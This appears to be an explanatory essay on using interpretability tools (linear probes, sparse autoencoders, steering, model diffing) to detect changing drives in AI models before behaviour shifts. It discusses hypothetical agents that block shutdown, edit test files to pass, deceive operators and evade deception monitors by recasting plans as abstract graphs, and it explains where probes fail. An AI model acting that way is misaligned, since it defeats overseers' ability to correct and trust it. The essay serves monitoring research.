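# Can Monitoring an AI Model's Internals Give Early Warning That Its Drives Are Changing?

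## What a drive is and how a model's internals are read

Modern AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers therefore learn what a network does mostly by trying it out. They can also record every number it computes between input and output, and researchers in the field of interpretability have built tools that relate those numbers to concepts people recognise. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes using such tools as an "early warning system". A developer would monitor a model's internals during training and notice a shift in what the model tends to pursue before the shift showed in its behaviour.

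Suppose a developer training a coding assistant saves a copy of it, called a checkpoint, every thousand steps. In the same behavioural tests, the copies from steps 10,000 and 20,000 both refuse to help with fraud, report honestly when their code fails, and accept a notice that shutdown is coming. The developer then gives each copy some neutral prompts, records its internal numbers and averages them. The later copy's average has moved along a line that, in the original model, separated deceptive answers from honest ones. The developer has to decide whether to stop the run, knowing that the model's aims may have begun to change in a way the tests are too weak to show, or that it may only have learned a new programming language, which also moved the average along that line.

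*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a similar procedure. It fixes seven such lines in a model before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), then uses 115 neutral prompts to measure the model's position along them at every checkpoint.

### Drives, goals and preferences

A *drive* is a system's standing tendency to bring about certain outcomes across many situations, whether or not it represents those outcomes as goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word more narrowly, for tendencies that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking AI systems will show "unless explicitly counteracted", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The broader definition is more useful for monitoring because nobody knows in advance whether a given model seeks goals at all. A *goal* is an outcome that the system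 represents and selects actions to reach. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) similarly defines a system as having internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes, shown in choices between them.

Suppose two agents look after a company's servers, and both block attempts to shut them down. Planner represents the outcome in which it keeps running, predicts how each action would affect that outcome, and picks the action that protects it. Reflex earned high scores in training by closing pop-up windows that interrupted its work. The shutdown notice arrives as a pop-up, so Reflex closes it without representing what would happen otherwise. Both agents have a drive to avoid shutdown, but only Planner has survival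 as a goal.

Models with different drives can be impossible to tell apart by their behaviour under ordinary conditions. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from the objective that its internal computation uses, if it uses one. A bottle cap, they note, keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. On their account, whether a system optimises for something is a fact about its internal structure, which is the basic reason for looking at internals. They also give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. An agent that learned to reach doors and one that learned to reach red things may behave identically in those mazes, and differ only in a maze with blue doors.

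We can still tell Planner from Reflex by their behaviour if we change what their actions lead to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. If we tell both agents that a shutdown is now a ten-minute pause, after which they resume with everything intact, Planner stops blocking it because blocking no longer protects anything, while Reflex keeps closing the window. If we let the operator use a switch on the wall, Planner looks for a way to stop that too, while Reflex doesn't respond to it.

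Psychologists run the same kind of test on animals. *Investigating habits* describes a version in which an animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea, and returns the animal to the lever with no food available. An animal that presses to get the food should press less, while one that presses out of habit should continue as before. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the experimenter fails to make the outcome properly worthless, a goal-directed action will look like a habit. Planner would likewise look like Reflex if the notice about the ten-minute pause failed to change its predictions. The test also has a limit specific to machines. Kenton and colleagues observe that a learned network generally cannot adapt once training has frozen it,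 so the "agent" is often the network together with the process that trained it. A language model, however, can at least read about the change in its prompt.

Some shutdown avoidance can be explained without a survival goal or a habit. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a model that disabled a shutdown script because it could not both finish its maths problems and comply with the shutdown.

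Preferences need a separate word because a system can rank outcomes without doing anything to bring them about. A chat model that is repeatedly asked to choose between two outcomes may give answers that form a steady ranking, even if it never plans. *Utility Engineering* (2025) calls preferences coherent when they are complete (for any two outcomes, the system favours one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it favours A over B and B over C, it favours A over C). If preferences are coherent, a researcher can give each outcome a number, its utility U, such that U(A) > U(B) exactly when the system favours A over B. Only the order of the utilities matters, so doubling them all leaves the ranking unchanged. A researcher could compare the rankings of two checkpoints to see which outcomes had changed places.

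These distinctions affect what a monitor can detect. Planner represents its own survival and uses that representation to choose actions, so a good enough tool could locate the representation. Reflex has only a link between a cue and a response, so a monitor looking for the concept of survival would find nothing in it, no matter how reliably it blocked shutdowns.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the deeper difficulty that systems with the same goal may implement it in radically different ways, that a single system may contain several implementations, and that part of what makes something a goal may lie in the environment. A mouse can head for cheese, for example, without representing the whole goal. If this is right, failing to find a goal representation is only weak evidence that a system has no goal. The objection seems weaker against a positive finding, since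 a representation that guides action is informative wherever it is found. Ngo and colleagues also leave open how far existing networks plan towards internally represented goals. So it seems sensible to monitor for changes in drives, the wider class, and to require separate evidence before concluding that a model has acquired a goal.

### What growing capability covers

People who ask whether drives change as models become more capable may mean any of three comparisons. The closest is between checkpoints of one training run. Each checkpoint is a slightly adjusted version of the last, so the internal layout has some chance of staying the same. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the released version may show no visible trace of behaviour that evaluators could have detected mid-training, so intermediate checkpoints matter as much as the final one.

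Researchers also compare larger and smaller models from one family. A larger model usually computes longer lists of numbers at each step, so a detector built for the smaller model does not fit it. Researchers then have to build a second detector and argue that both measure the same thing. The scale of the numbers also differs between models. *Trait-space Monitoring* divides each model's drift by the typical size of its activations before comparing models, because that size varies about eightyfold across the models it covers.

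Comparisons between successive generations of a developer's models probably matter most in practice, but they are the hardest to interpret. Size, data and training methods may all change at once, so any internal difference could have many causes.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Training sets the model's weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights as it processes an input, so they vary from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed. Researchers usually read activations from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer receives, updates by adding to the numbers, and passes on. *MoRFI* (2026) describes it as a communication channel between layers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma 3 1B,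 a small Google model whose residual stream has 1,152 numbers per token.

Such a list is a point in a space of 1,152 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, say from formal to casual or from honest to deceptive. Most monitoring relies on the assumption that the properties of interest line up with directions. If they do, measuring a property means finding how far along its line the point lies.

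### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off the activations:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Multiplying each activation by its matching weight and adding the results gives w·h. The list w is the direction, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it.

Suppose a model has only three activations, and a probe for deception has w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = −1. At the earlier checkpoint, a prompt produces h = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), and the score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.9. At the later checkpoint, the same prompt produces h = (1.5, −0.2, 1.2), and the score is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.5. The usual formula for converting a score to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), gives about 0.29 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.82 for the later one. Now suppose training had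 instead moved the activations to (2.5, 1.3, 0.4). This is a larger change than the first change, but the score is still 2.5 − 2.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.9, because movement at right angles to w does not affect the score.

The values of w and b come from labelled examples. A researcher collects texts in which a model deceives and texts in which it is honest, records the activations, and fits the weights that best separate the two sets, normally by logistic regression. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors, fits one probe at every layer and keeps the one that does best on examples not used for fitting. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reads a single layer and averages over all the tokens of a response except the last five. In both cases, the labelled examples determine what the probe detects. If all the deceptive examples concerned money, a deception probe might well detect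 talk about money instead.

Researchers commonly grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if a probe scores two deceptive texts at 1.5 and 0.2 and two honest ones at 0.4 and −0.9, the deceptive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks cases, so someone still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm.

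### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds the property that somebody labelled. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each dictionary entry is called a feature. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), slightly simplified, it works in two steps:

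encode: f = σ(E·h + e)

decode: ĥ = D·f + d

E and D are matrices, e and d are constants, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in the list f measures how strongly one feature is active, and f is usually much longer than h. The decoder uses f to approximate the original activations. Each feature's column in D is its direction in the space of activations.

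Training adjusts the matrices to keep a two-part loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied a loss of this form to language models. The sparsity term discourages the network from spreading each activation over thousands of features that mean nothing separately. A feature then tends to lower the total loss only if it captures something that recurs in the data. Some SAEs enforce sparsity by a rule instead of a penalty. The SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) has a dictionary of 2.1 million features and keeps only the 64 most active for each token.

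The features have no labels at first, so researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a description of it, often using another model. This description is an interpretation and can be wrong.

### Steering and model diffing

Probes and SAEs pick up correlations. A direction may track deception without having any part in producing it, much as a thermometer tracks a fever. Steering tests for a causal role by adding a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

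h′ = h + α·v

A negative α subtracts the direction. In the toy model, adding half of w to the earlier checkpoint's activations gives (1, −0.7, 0.65) and raises the probe's score from −0.9 to 1.725. Adding w always raises the score, so the rise is not evidence that the direction affects behavior. The experiment has to check whether adding the direction makes the model's answers more deceptive and subtracting it makes them less so. Strong steering can also make a model incoherent, so Wang and colleagues cap the strength at a level where the output still makes sense.

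Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, a researcher runs the same prompts through both versions, passes the activations through one SAE, and computes for each feature i:

Δᵢ = (mean activation of feature i after training) − (mean activation before)

The researcher then ranks the features by Δᵢ, steers with those near the top to see which affect the behaviour in question, and reads their strongest examples to find out what they represent.

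The SAE has to stay the same throughout so that, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* explains, a change in a feature's activity reflects a change in the model and not in the dictionary. But a dictionary learned from the old version may have no entry for something that only the new version represents. An alternative is the crosscoder, which learns a joint dictionary from both versions and can be used to find features that belong to only one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that, with this method, some apparent differences between models can come from how the dictionary was trained.

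### Four tests of an early warning

How useful an internal signal is as a warning depends on its lead time, specificity, transfer and coverage. A signal can be real, and even help cause behaviour, without being useful as a warning.

Lead time is how far the signal precedes the first behavioural sign. Researchers can measure it in training steps, in the share of bad data that a training set must contain, or in model versions. If a probe crosses its threshold at step 12,000 and the first deceptive answer appears at step 18,000, the lead time is 6,000 steps. The figure depends on the behavioural tests as well as the probe, because careless tests find the first bad answer late and make the lead time look longer. A long lead isn't guaranteed, and Ngo and colleagues note that previously unobserved properties of networks may surface with little lead time.

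Specificity means few false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of healthy checkpoints will interrupt a run of 200 healthy checkpoints about ten times. AUROC can hide this problem. For example, a detector might rank 90% of harmless cases below every real one, while the other 10% score higher than half of the real cases and lower than the rest. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but any threshold strict enough to keep false alarms under 10% misses at least half the real cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes the general point, about monitors for AI agents, that a high AUROC does not ensure detection at a low false-alarm rate.

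To pass the test of transfer, a monitor must also keep working after training changes the model. If further training changed the model's representation of deception so that it raised the second of the three toy activations instead of lowering it, the old probe's score could fall as deception rose. Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint would require labelled examples, and the most relevant ones would show the changed model misbehaving. An early warning should come before those examples exist. *Trait-space Monitoring* avoids this problem by taking all its directions from the model as it was before fine-tuning, but it depends entirely on those directions keeping their meaning.

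Coverage is the ability to catch changes that nobody foresaw. Probes are weak at this because each one measures a single direction that somebody chose. SAEs are more promising, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends them for this purpose. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* similarly favours SAEs for discovering the unexpected, and a purpose-built dataset when there is a clear thing to study.

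Wide coverage makes specificity harder to achieve. With 2.1 million features, a rule that wrongly flags one harmless feature in a thousand would produce about 2,100 false alarms for every pair of checkpoints, so the list needs a further filter. Wang and colleagues take the 1,000 features with the largest increases and keep those that produce the behaviour they are studying when steered. That filter works only for someone who already knows which behaviour to look for.

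## Arguments about whether a changing drive would show before behaviour changes

A developer who hopes to catch a changing drive early by monitoring a model's internals relies on four premises:

1. A model's internal states cause its behaviour.
2. Models with different drives differ internally in ways that someone can measure.
3. The difference appears before the behaviour does.
4. An observer can recognise the difference without having seen the behaviour.

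They get harder to defend as the list goes on, and all four have to hold for the same change in the same model.

### Internal states cause behaviour

A network computes its answer from its activations, which it computes from its weights and the prompt. If two checkpoints answer the same prompt differently, with any random choices held fixed, their internals must differ. We can say more about a system that pursues a target. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has to compare the room's temperature with that setting, so anyone who takes it apart can find the setting before the room reaches 20 degrees. Similarly, an agent that plans has to compare the outcomes it predicts, so the part that compares them must carry information about which outcome ranks highest. Ngo and colleagues expect trained networks to choose actions this way, using representations of plans, outcomes and values.

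Some causes of behaviour lie outside the network, though. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, a copy that reads "the budget matters more than the deadline" will act differently from a copy with identical weights that doesn't. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related point in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He argues that whether deceiving the operators would advance an AI's objectives is a fact about the world, and that a system good at exploiting useful facts in general may exploit that one.

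Neither point refutes the premise, because notes and facts can affect an answer only through the activations that produce it. But this guarantees only that the relevant information is present while the model acts, so a test with a neutral prompt the day before might still show nothing.

### Different drives leave measurable differences

Suppose one neuron in a model computes max(0, t − 10), where t measures how clearly a prompt shows that nobody is supervising. On the developer's neutral prompts, t never rises above 3, so the neuron outputs zero. Training then changes the neuron's outgoing connections so that it promotes concealing errors instead of reporting them. The average activations on the neutral prompts stay the same, so measuring them more precisely wouldn't reveal the change. On a prompt with t = 12, the neuron outputs 2, and the activations that depend on it differ between the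 two checkpoints. The second premise therefore depends on the developer's choice of prompts. Comparing weights would reveal a change, but nearly all weights change in any training run, so the comparison would mean little by itself.

Omohundro gives a reason to expect drives to become easier to read as systems become more capable. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up any better off by its own standards. A system that can modify itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and the expected utility theorem from economics implies that an agent without them behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The system also has a reason to work out its goals, which its designers may have left buried in a complicated algorithm, so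 that its future versions will serve them. Omohundro concludes that such a system would represent its utility function explicitly and protect it. If so, a monitor could read the system's goals from that representation.

However, the theorem is about choices, and an agent can choose as if it had a utility function without storing one anywhere. The argument about self-modification also assumes a system that edits its own code with its goals in mind. Developers mostly change current networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to improve performance in training. Gradient descent doesn't reward a network for having goals that are easy to read.

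The talk's better-known claim is that almost any goal produces the same few drives. A robot whose only goal is to play chess will resist being turned off, because it can't play without power. It will try to acquire computing time, energy and matter, because they help it play. It will protect its utility function, because a future version with other goals would stop pursuing chess. Researchers call these drives instrumental because each is a means to another goal.

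This helps a monitor because a detector for self-protection would be useful whatever the robot's final goal was. But the robot doesn't need to store a drive for self-protection. It can work out what to do when somebody reaches for the plug, using its goal of playing chess and its knowledge of electricity. Until then, a monitor would find only that harmless-looking goal and knowledge.

### The difference comes first

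An internal signal can come before a behaviour either within a single run of the model or across training. Filan (2024), in *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, interviewed a researcher about chess-playing networks that look ahead internally, so they contain information about later moves before anyone plays them. A monitor that could read such information might block one bad action. An early warning about a drive requires the signal to appear at an earlier training checkpoint than the first bad behaviour, and look-ahead in a finished network is not evidence that it would.

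A better reason to expect internal signs before behaviour changes during training is that some dangerous behaviour requires several precursors. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton discusses four precursors of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. He argues that two of them, long-term goals and situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and that it is in training), are very unlikely to appear in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. He also argues that the risk depends largely on the order in which the precursors develop, and that the dangerous orders are unlikely. He makes these arguments to show that deceptive alignment is improbable, but they are also relevant to monitoring, because if the precursors arrive one at a time, a developer could look for each and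 stop training before all four were present.

A probe may also give early warning when training changes a drive gradually, although how early depends on how thoroughly the developer tests behaviour. Suppose a score s measures a model's lean towards concealing errors, and the model conceals an error with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At the start s is −9, so about one answer in 8,000 is bad, and training raises s by 1 every 1,000 steps. A probe that can detect a change of 1 gives a warning at step 1,000. A behavioural test with 1,000 prompts per checkpoint finds on average 0.12 bad answers at the start, 0.34 at step 1,000 and 0.91 at step 2,000, so the first one will most likely turn up around step 2,000, about 1,000 steps after the probe's warning. A test with 100,000 prompts would remove that lead, because it would find about 12 bad answers at the start and more than 30 at step 1,000. The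 internal and behavioural changes happen together in this example, and the probe gives an earlier warning only because it is more sensitive than the smaller test. That sensitivity is still useful where behavioural tests are slow, expensive or dangerous, as with tasks that take an agent days.

*Deep Deceptiveness* questions whether the change would be gradual. Gradient descent takes small steps, but a small step can still make a large difference to what a monitor is tracking. A model can build up a general skill over thousands of harmless problems and then apply it to a problem where it produces deception. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues instead that scaling and better algorithms improve capabilities continuously. It attributes humans' rapid lead over other animals to culture, which removed one particular bottleneck by letting them accumulate knowledge across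 generations. I think the two claims are compatible, because developers could measure a smoothly growing skill at many checkpoints and still not know when the model will first use it against them.

### Recognising a drive that nobody has seen in action

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the fourth premise. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and humans pick a plan whose predicted video looks good. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows it. To predict that video, the network may well have to represent the theft. The humans want to extract the information the network has about what each plan would do.

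An obvious method is to train a second network, called a reporter, to read the first network's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Humans supply the right answers in cases they understand. Two kinds of reporter would score perfectly on those cases. A direct translator finds the first network's own information about the diamond and reports it. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers unless the camera has fooled the people labelling the examples.

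A deception probe is a very simple reporter, so it could fail in the same way. People label its training examples, so it may learn what looks deceptive to people. If a model later deceived its operators in a way no labeller would have noticed, such a probe would score it as honest.

Christiano and his co-authors look for worst cases, and a linear probe seems less exposed to this problem than a large reporter because it can't carry out a long simulation of a human. It can pick up "what a person would think" only if the model already computes that and represents it linearly. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing might do so, but researchers can test for the problem by building cases in which they know the truth and the labellers don't.

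Soares also worries that an AI system trained to describe its own reasoning might understand its internals but not care to report them. This worry doesn't apply directly to a probe that developers fit themselves, which is an advantage of reading a model's activations over asking it questions.

### When training strengthens a trait the model already represents

How well the premises hold depends on how the drive changes. Monitoring is easiest when the model already represents the trait. A language model's training text describes both honest clerks and swindlers, so the model can represent both kinds of character before any fine-tuning. Training on bad examples might simply make it act like a swindler more often, and the persona features that Wang and colleagues found support this explanation.

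A monitor could then detect that a direction or feature already present in the original model had become more active on prompts unrelated to the training data. Researchers could have learned to recognise it from stories about swindlers, even if the model had never swindled anyone.

The main danger is a false alarm, because a model learning to catch fraud also has to represent fraud. A developer might distinguish this from a changing drive by checking when the fraud feature is active. If it is active only while the model reads suspicious invoices, it probably represents the topic. If it is active while the model writes answers about gardening, the developer has more reason to worry, and can use steering to test whether the feature affects the model's behaviour.

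### When new abilities open new means to an old goal

Suppose a coding agent always takes the action that it expects to pass the most tests. It can write quick code, which passes five tests out of ten, or careful code, which passes eight, so it writes careful code. After further training it also knows which file holds the tests and how to edit them, and editing them passes all ten. In symbols, it chooses

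a* = argmax U(a), over all actions a in A

where U(a) is the number of tests passed and A is the set of actions it knows how to take. U has stayed the same while A has grown from two actions to three. The agent has gone from diligence to cheating, and a perfect comparison of its goals before and after would correctly find no change.

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects something like this on a much larger scale, which he calls the sharp left turn. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines this as a scenario where an AI's capabilities generalise across many domains during training, while alignment properties that held earlier fail to generalise. Soares argues that many different training problems teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as different practical problems rely on the same arithmetic, so capable systems tend to converge on similar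 ways of thinking. He argues that the goals they apply this thinking to can vary, and that nothing comparable pulls those goals towards what the developers want.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their aim, but kept enjoying food and invented condoms. Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, interprets the argument as being about new options. Humans generated, selected and accumulated ideas until they had created things like ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, which weren't available when their drives formed. Monitoring our ancestors' appetites would have revealed little, because the appetites barely changed.

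Soares applies this to shutdown. Developers might train a system to let certain operators remove it from a game, and it might comply every time. The training would have produced something like a reflex, which then has to compete with a planner that keeps getting better at working out what the system would lose by being shut down. This suggests measuring how strongly the reflex influences the model's choices, as well as whether it is present. A direction linked to accepting shutdown could stay just as active while affecting those choices less and less, and repeated steering tests might show the decline before the model first refused.

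*Deep Deceptiveness* tells a story about an AI that has no new goal and never has a thought its monitors would recognise as deceptive. The AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has learned internal mechanisms that shut deceptive thoughts down. It notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because the operators are reading the instructions, but the AI can't think about that, and it crudely extrapolates a more than 1% chance that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years. Whenever it looks into the cause, its safeguards interrupt the thought. So it uses a trick that has worked on other problems and translates the situation into an abstract graph. The operators become nodes, and numbers on the connections encode how carefully each one checks.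 The AI searches the graph and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. The safeguards have never operated on graphs, and making them do so might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

Soares says the details of the story are unlikely. Mark Xu, who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would get around the safeguard in such an exotic way rather than a more mundane one. A good detector might translate the whole plan back into ordinary terms and predict what it would lead the operators to believe. Still, the story shows that such a detector would need to work out the plan's consequences, which is much more than a line in activation space provides.

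In cases like these, a monitor should look for the ingredients of deception rather than a new goal. It could first detect knowledge of where the tests are, for example, or of how operators review requests. Soares also suggests having the system raise a flag whenever a clever new combination of ideas makes its predicted chance of success jump. This signal wouldn't depend on anyone recognising deception, but it would also flag many harmless good ideas, which people would have to review.

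### When the system reinterprets its goals

Developers train agents to work out what a user means and to break a large task into smaller ones. Both skills require asking what a goal is for. An agent that works for long enough might ask what the user's instruction is for, and then what its habit of following instructions is for. It might conclude that its real aim was always to protect the user's welfare, or to earn high ratings. If it has a memory, it can save that conclusion and act on it the next day.

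Nobody has trained the model in the meantime, so its weights are unchanged and comparing checkpoints would show no difference. A monitor would have to observe the running agent. The first sign would probably appear in its written reasoning, or in its activations while it reasoned about its purpose, and the next in the notes it saved.

Omohundro argues that an agent normally has a strong reason to preserve its utility function, since a version of itself with other goals would work against its present ones. He mentions a few exceptions, such as an agent that chooses to value retaliation so that its threats are credible. But an agent can't preserve its goals until it has decided what they are, and a language model's goals aren't clearly written down anywhere. The model could radically reinterpret them while believing it was only clarifying them.

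Training may also fix some drives too deeply for reasoning to change. People stay thirsty even when they ask themselves why they get thirsty. But they can act against an appetite for a goal they have adopted by reflection, as hunger strikers do. A monitor that accurately measured hunger on the first day of a strike would show that it was strong, and someone relying on that reading would wrongly predict that the strikers were about to eat.

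De Blanc (2011) describes a version of the problem in which nobody sets out to rethink a goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, he considers an agent whose utility function refers to the states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the old states may no longer exist, leaving the goal undefined. He proposes finding a probabilistic map between the new states and the old ones that preserves, as nearly as possible, how actions lead from state to state. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. His proposal is for designers, and a trained network may resolve the crisis quite differently.

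### A concept that splits under the monitor

An ontological crisis can disable a probe as well as a goal. Suppose a model at first doesn't distinguish what users approve of from what benefits them, because the two nearly always went together in its training data. It represents both as a single number v between −1 and 1. For simplicity, let its activations be h = (v, 0), with the second number unused. The developer fits a "user approval" probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and tracks the average score of the model's answers on 100 prompts. A rise would suggest that the model had started pursuing approval for its own sake. At the first checkpoint, every answer has v = 0.6, so the average is 0.6.

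The model then learns to tell the two apart. Call expected approval A and expected benefit B. The first activation now carries what they share, and the second carries the difference:

h = ((A + B)/2, (A − B)/2)

On ordinary answers A equals B, so the probe gives the same score as before. The score is 0 both for a flattering answer that harms the user (A = 1, B = −1, so h = (0, 1)) and for a candid answer that helps the user but annoys them (A = −1, B = 1, so h = (0, −1)).

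Suppose the model comes to pursue approval and flatters users harmfully on 20 of the 100 prompts. Expected approval rises from 0.6 to 0.68, but the average probe score falls to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48. The score would also be 0.48 if the model had come to pursue benefit instead and given candid answers on those 20 prompts, so the score doesn't distinguish these opposite changes and is reassuring in both cases.

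If the model's old goal was to raise v, that goal doesn't determine whether it should now choose flattery or candour. On de Blanc's approach, the map might link flattery half to the old state with v = 1, because the user is pleased, and half to the old state with v = −1, because things then go badly. Candour would get the same even split, because the user is displeased but things then go well. Both would have a translated utility of zero, so the agent would be indifferent between them.

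A new probe with w = (1, 1) would measure approval correctly, scoring the flattering answer at 1 and the candid one at −1. But to train it, the developer would need labelled examples in which approval and benefit conflict, and would have to think of looking for them. A monitor that needs no labels could detect that the second activation is no longer always zero. In a real model, the sign might be that an old sparse autoencoder now reconstructs the activations less accurately. That would show that some new distinction had appeared, but not which one or how it would affect the model's behaviour.

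### What experiments could check

Researchers can test many of these ideas on models small enough to train repeatedly. If training mainly strengthens existing traits, activation along directions chosen before fine-tuning should rise steadily with the share of bad examples, and should predict which copies of the model later misbehave. Experimenters could check whether the internal signal's lead over behaviour is more than a result of weak tests by making the behavioural tests a hundred times larger and measuring the lead again. Testing Wheaton's argument about precursors would require measuring each precursor separately at every checkpoint, over many training runs. The precursors would be most useful for warning if they appeared in a consistent order.

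Omohundro's argument implies that goals should become easier to decode as capability grows, so a simple probe should predict a stronger model's choices in new situations better than a weaker model's. Comparing models of different sizes could help test this, provided the stronger model isn't just easier to predict from its behaviour.

An experimenter could test the argument about new means by giving an agent with a known goal a new tool, or teaching it an unrelated skill, and checking whether its behaviour changes while every reading of its goal stays the same. A more demanding test, based on Soares's story, would involve training a model against deception in ordinary language, then giving it the same problem as a puzzle about graphs. If Soares is right, detectors should miss more of the deceptive solutions in the puzzle, and the gap should grow as the model gets better at translating problems.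 If a detector that examines whole plans does equally well on both versions, that would count against his argument.

To study reinterpreted goals, an experimenter could have an agent reason at length about its purpose and save its conclusions as notes, then test the agent with and without them. If the change in behaviour disappears without the notes, it depended on them, and comparing checkpoints could not have revealed it.

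Testing the worry about splitting concepts would require a model trained on data in which two quantities always agree. Researchers would fit a probe, continue training the model on data that separates the quantities, and then try the old probe on cases where they conflict. They could test for human simulators in a similar way, by fitting a probe to the judgements of labellers who see only part of the evidence. Where the labellers are wrong, a direct translator should give the true answer, while a human simulator should repeat their mistake.

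The sharp left turn is the hardest to test in advance. Soares doesn't regard good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he expects systems to improve on measures of alignment before the turn. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems passing certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds. He also admits that most of the evidence he expects before the turn is already available, and calls this inconvenient. Experimenters could at least test his proposed mechanism by training a model to accept shutdown, improving its planning on unrelated tasks, and using steering to measure whether the trained habit loses its influence over the model's behaviour.

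## Probes trained on labelled examples of deception

Researchers can already check some of these doubts, because they have tested deception probes on models that lie, or at least seem to. Such probes could help track drives because a model whose aims had changed might hide the change from behavioural tests.

### How to build a deception probe

Much of the recent work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute. The procedure has five steps:

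1. Take short factual statements and put an instruction before each one, either to be honest or to deceive. Cut off the last five words of each statement.
2. Run these texts through the model and record the activations at one layer for the last five remaining tokens.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the honest set from the deceptive one.
4. Run the probe on harmless answers to everyday requests, average its score over each answer, and set the threshold at the level that only 1% of them exceed.
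5. Apply the probe to answers from scenarios unlike the training examples.

The last step is hard because a probe fitted to fragments of trivia has to work on something like office fraud. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one scenario that Apollo used, in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. The bot receives an insider tip, which company policy forbids it to trade on. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can admit this or lie.

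On a different set of role-playing scenarios, Apollo's probe caught 96% of the deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens in the harmless answers, although the probe scores each answer by the average across its tokens. When they set the threshold from those averages instead, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers.

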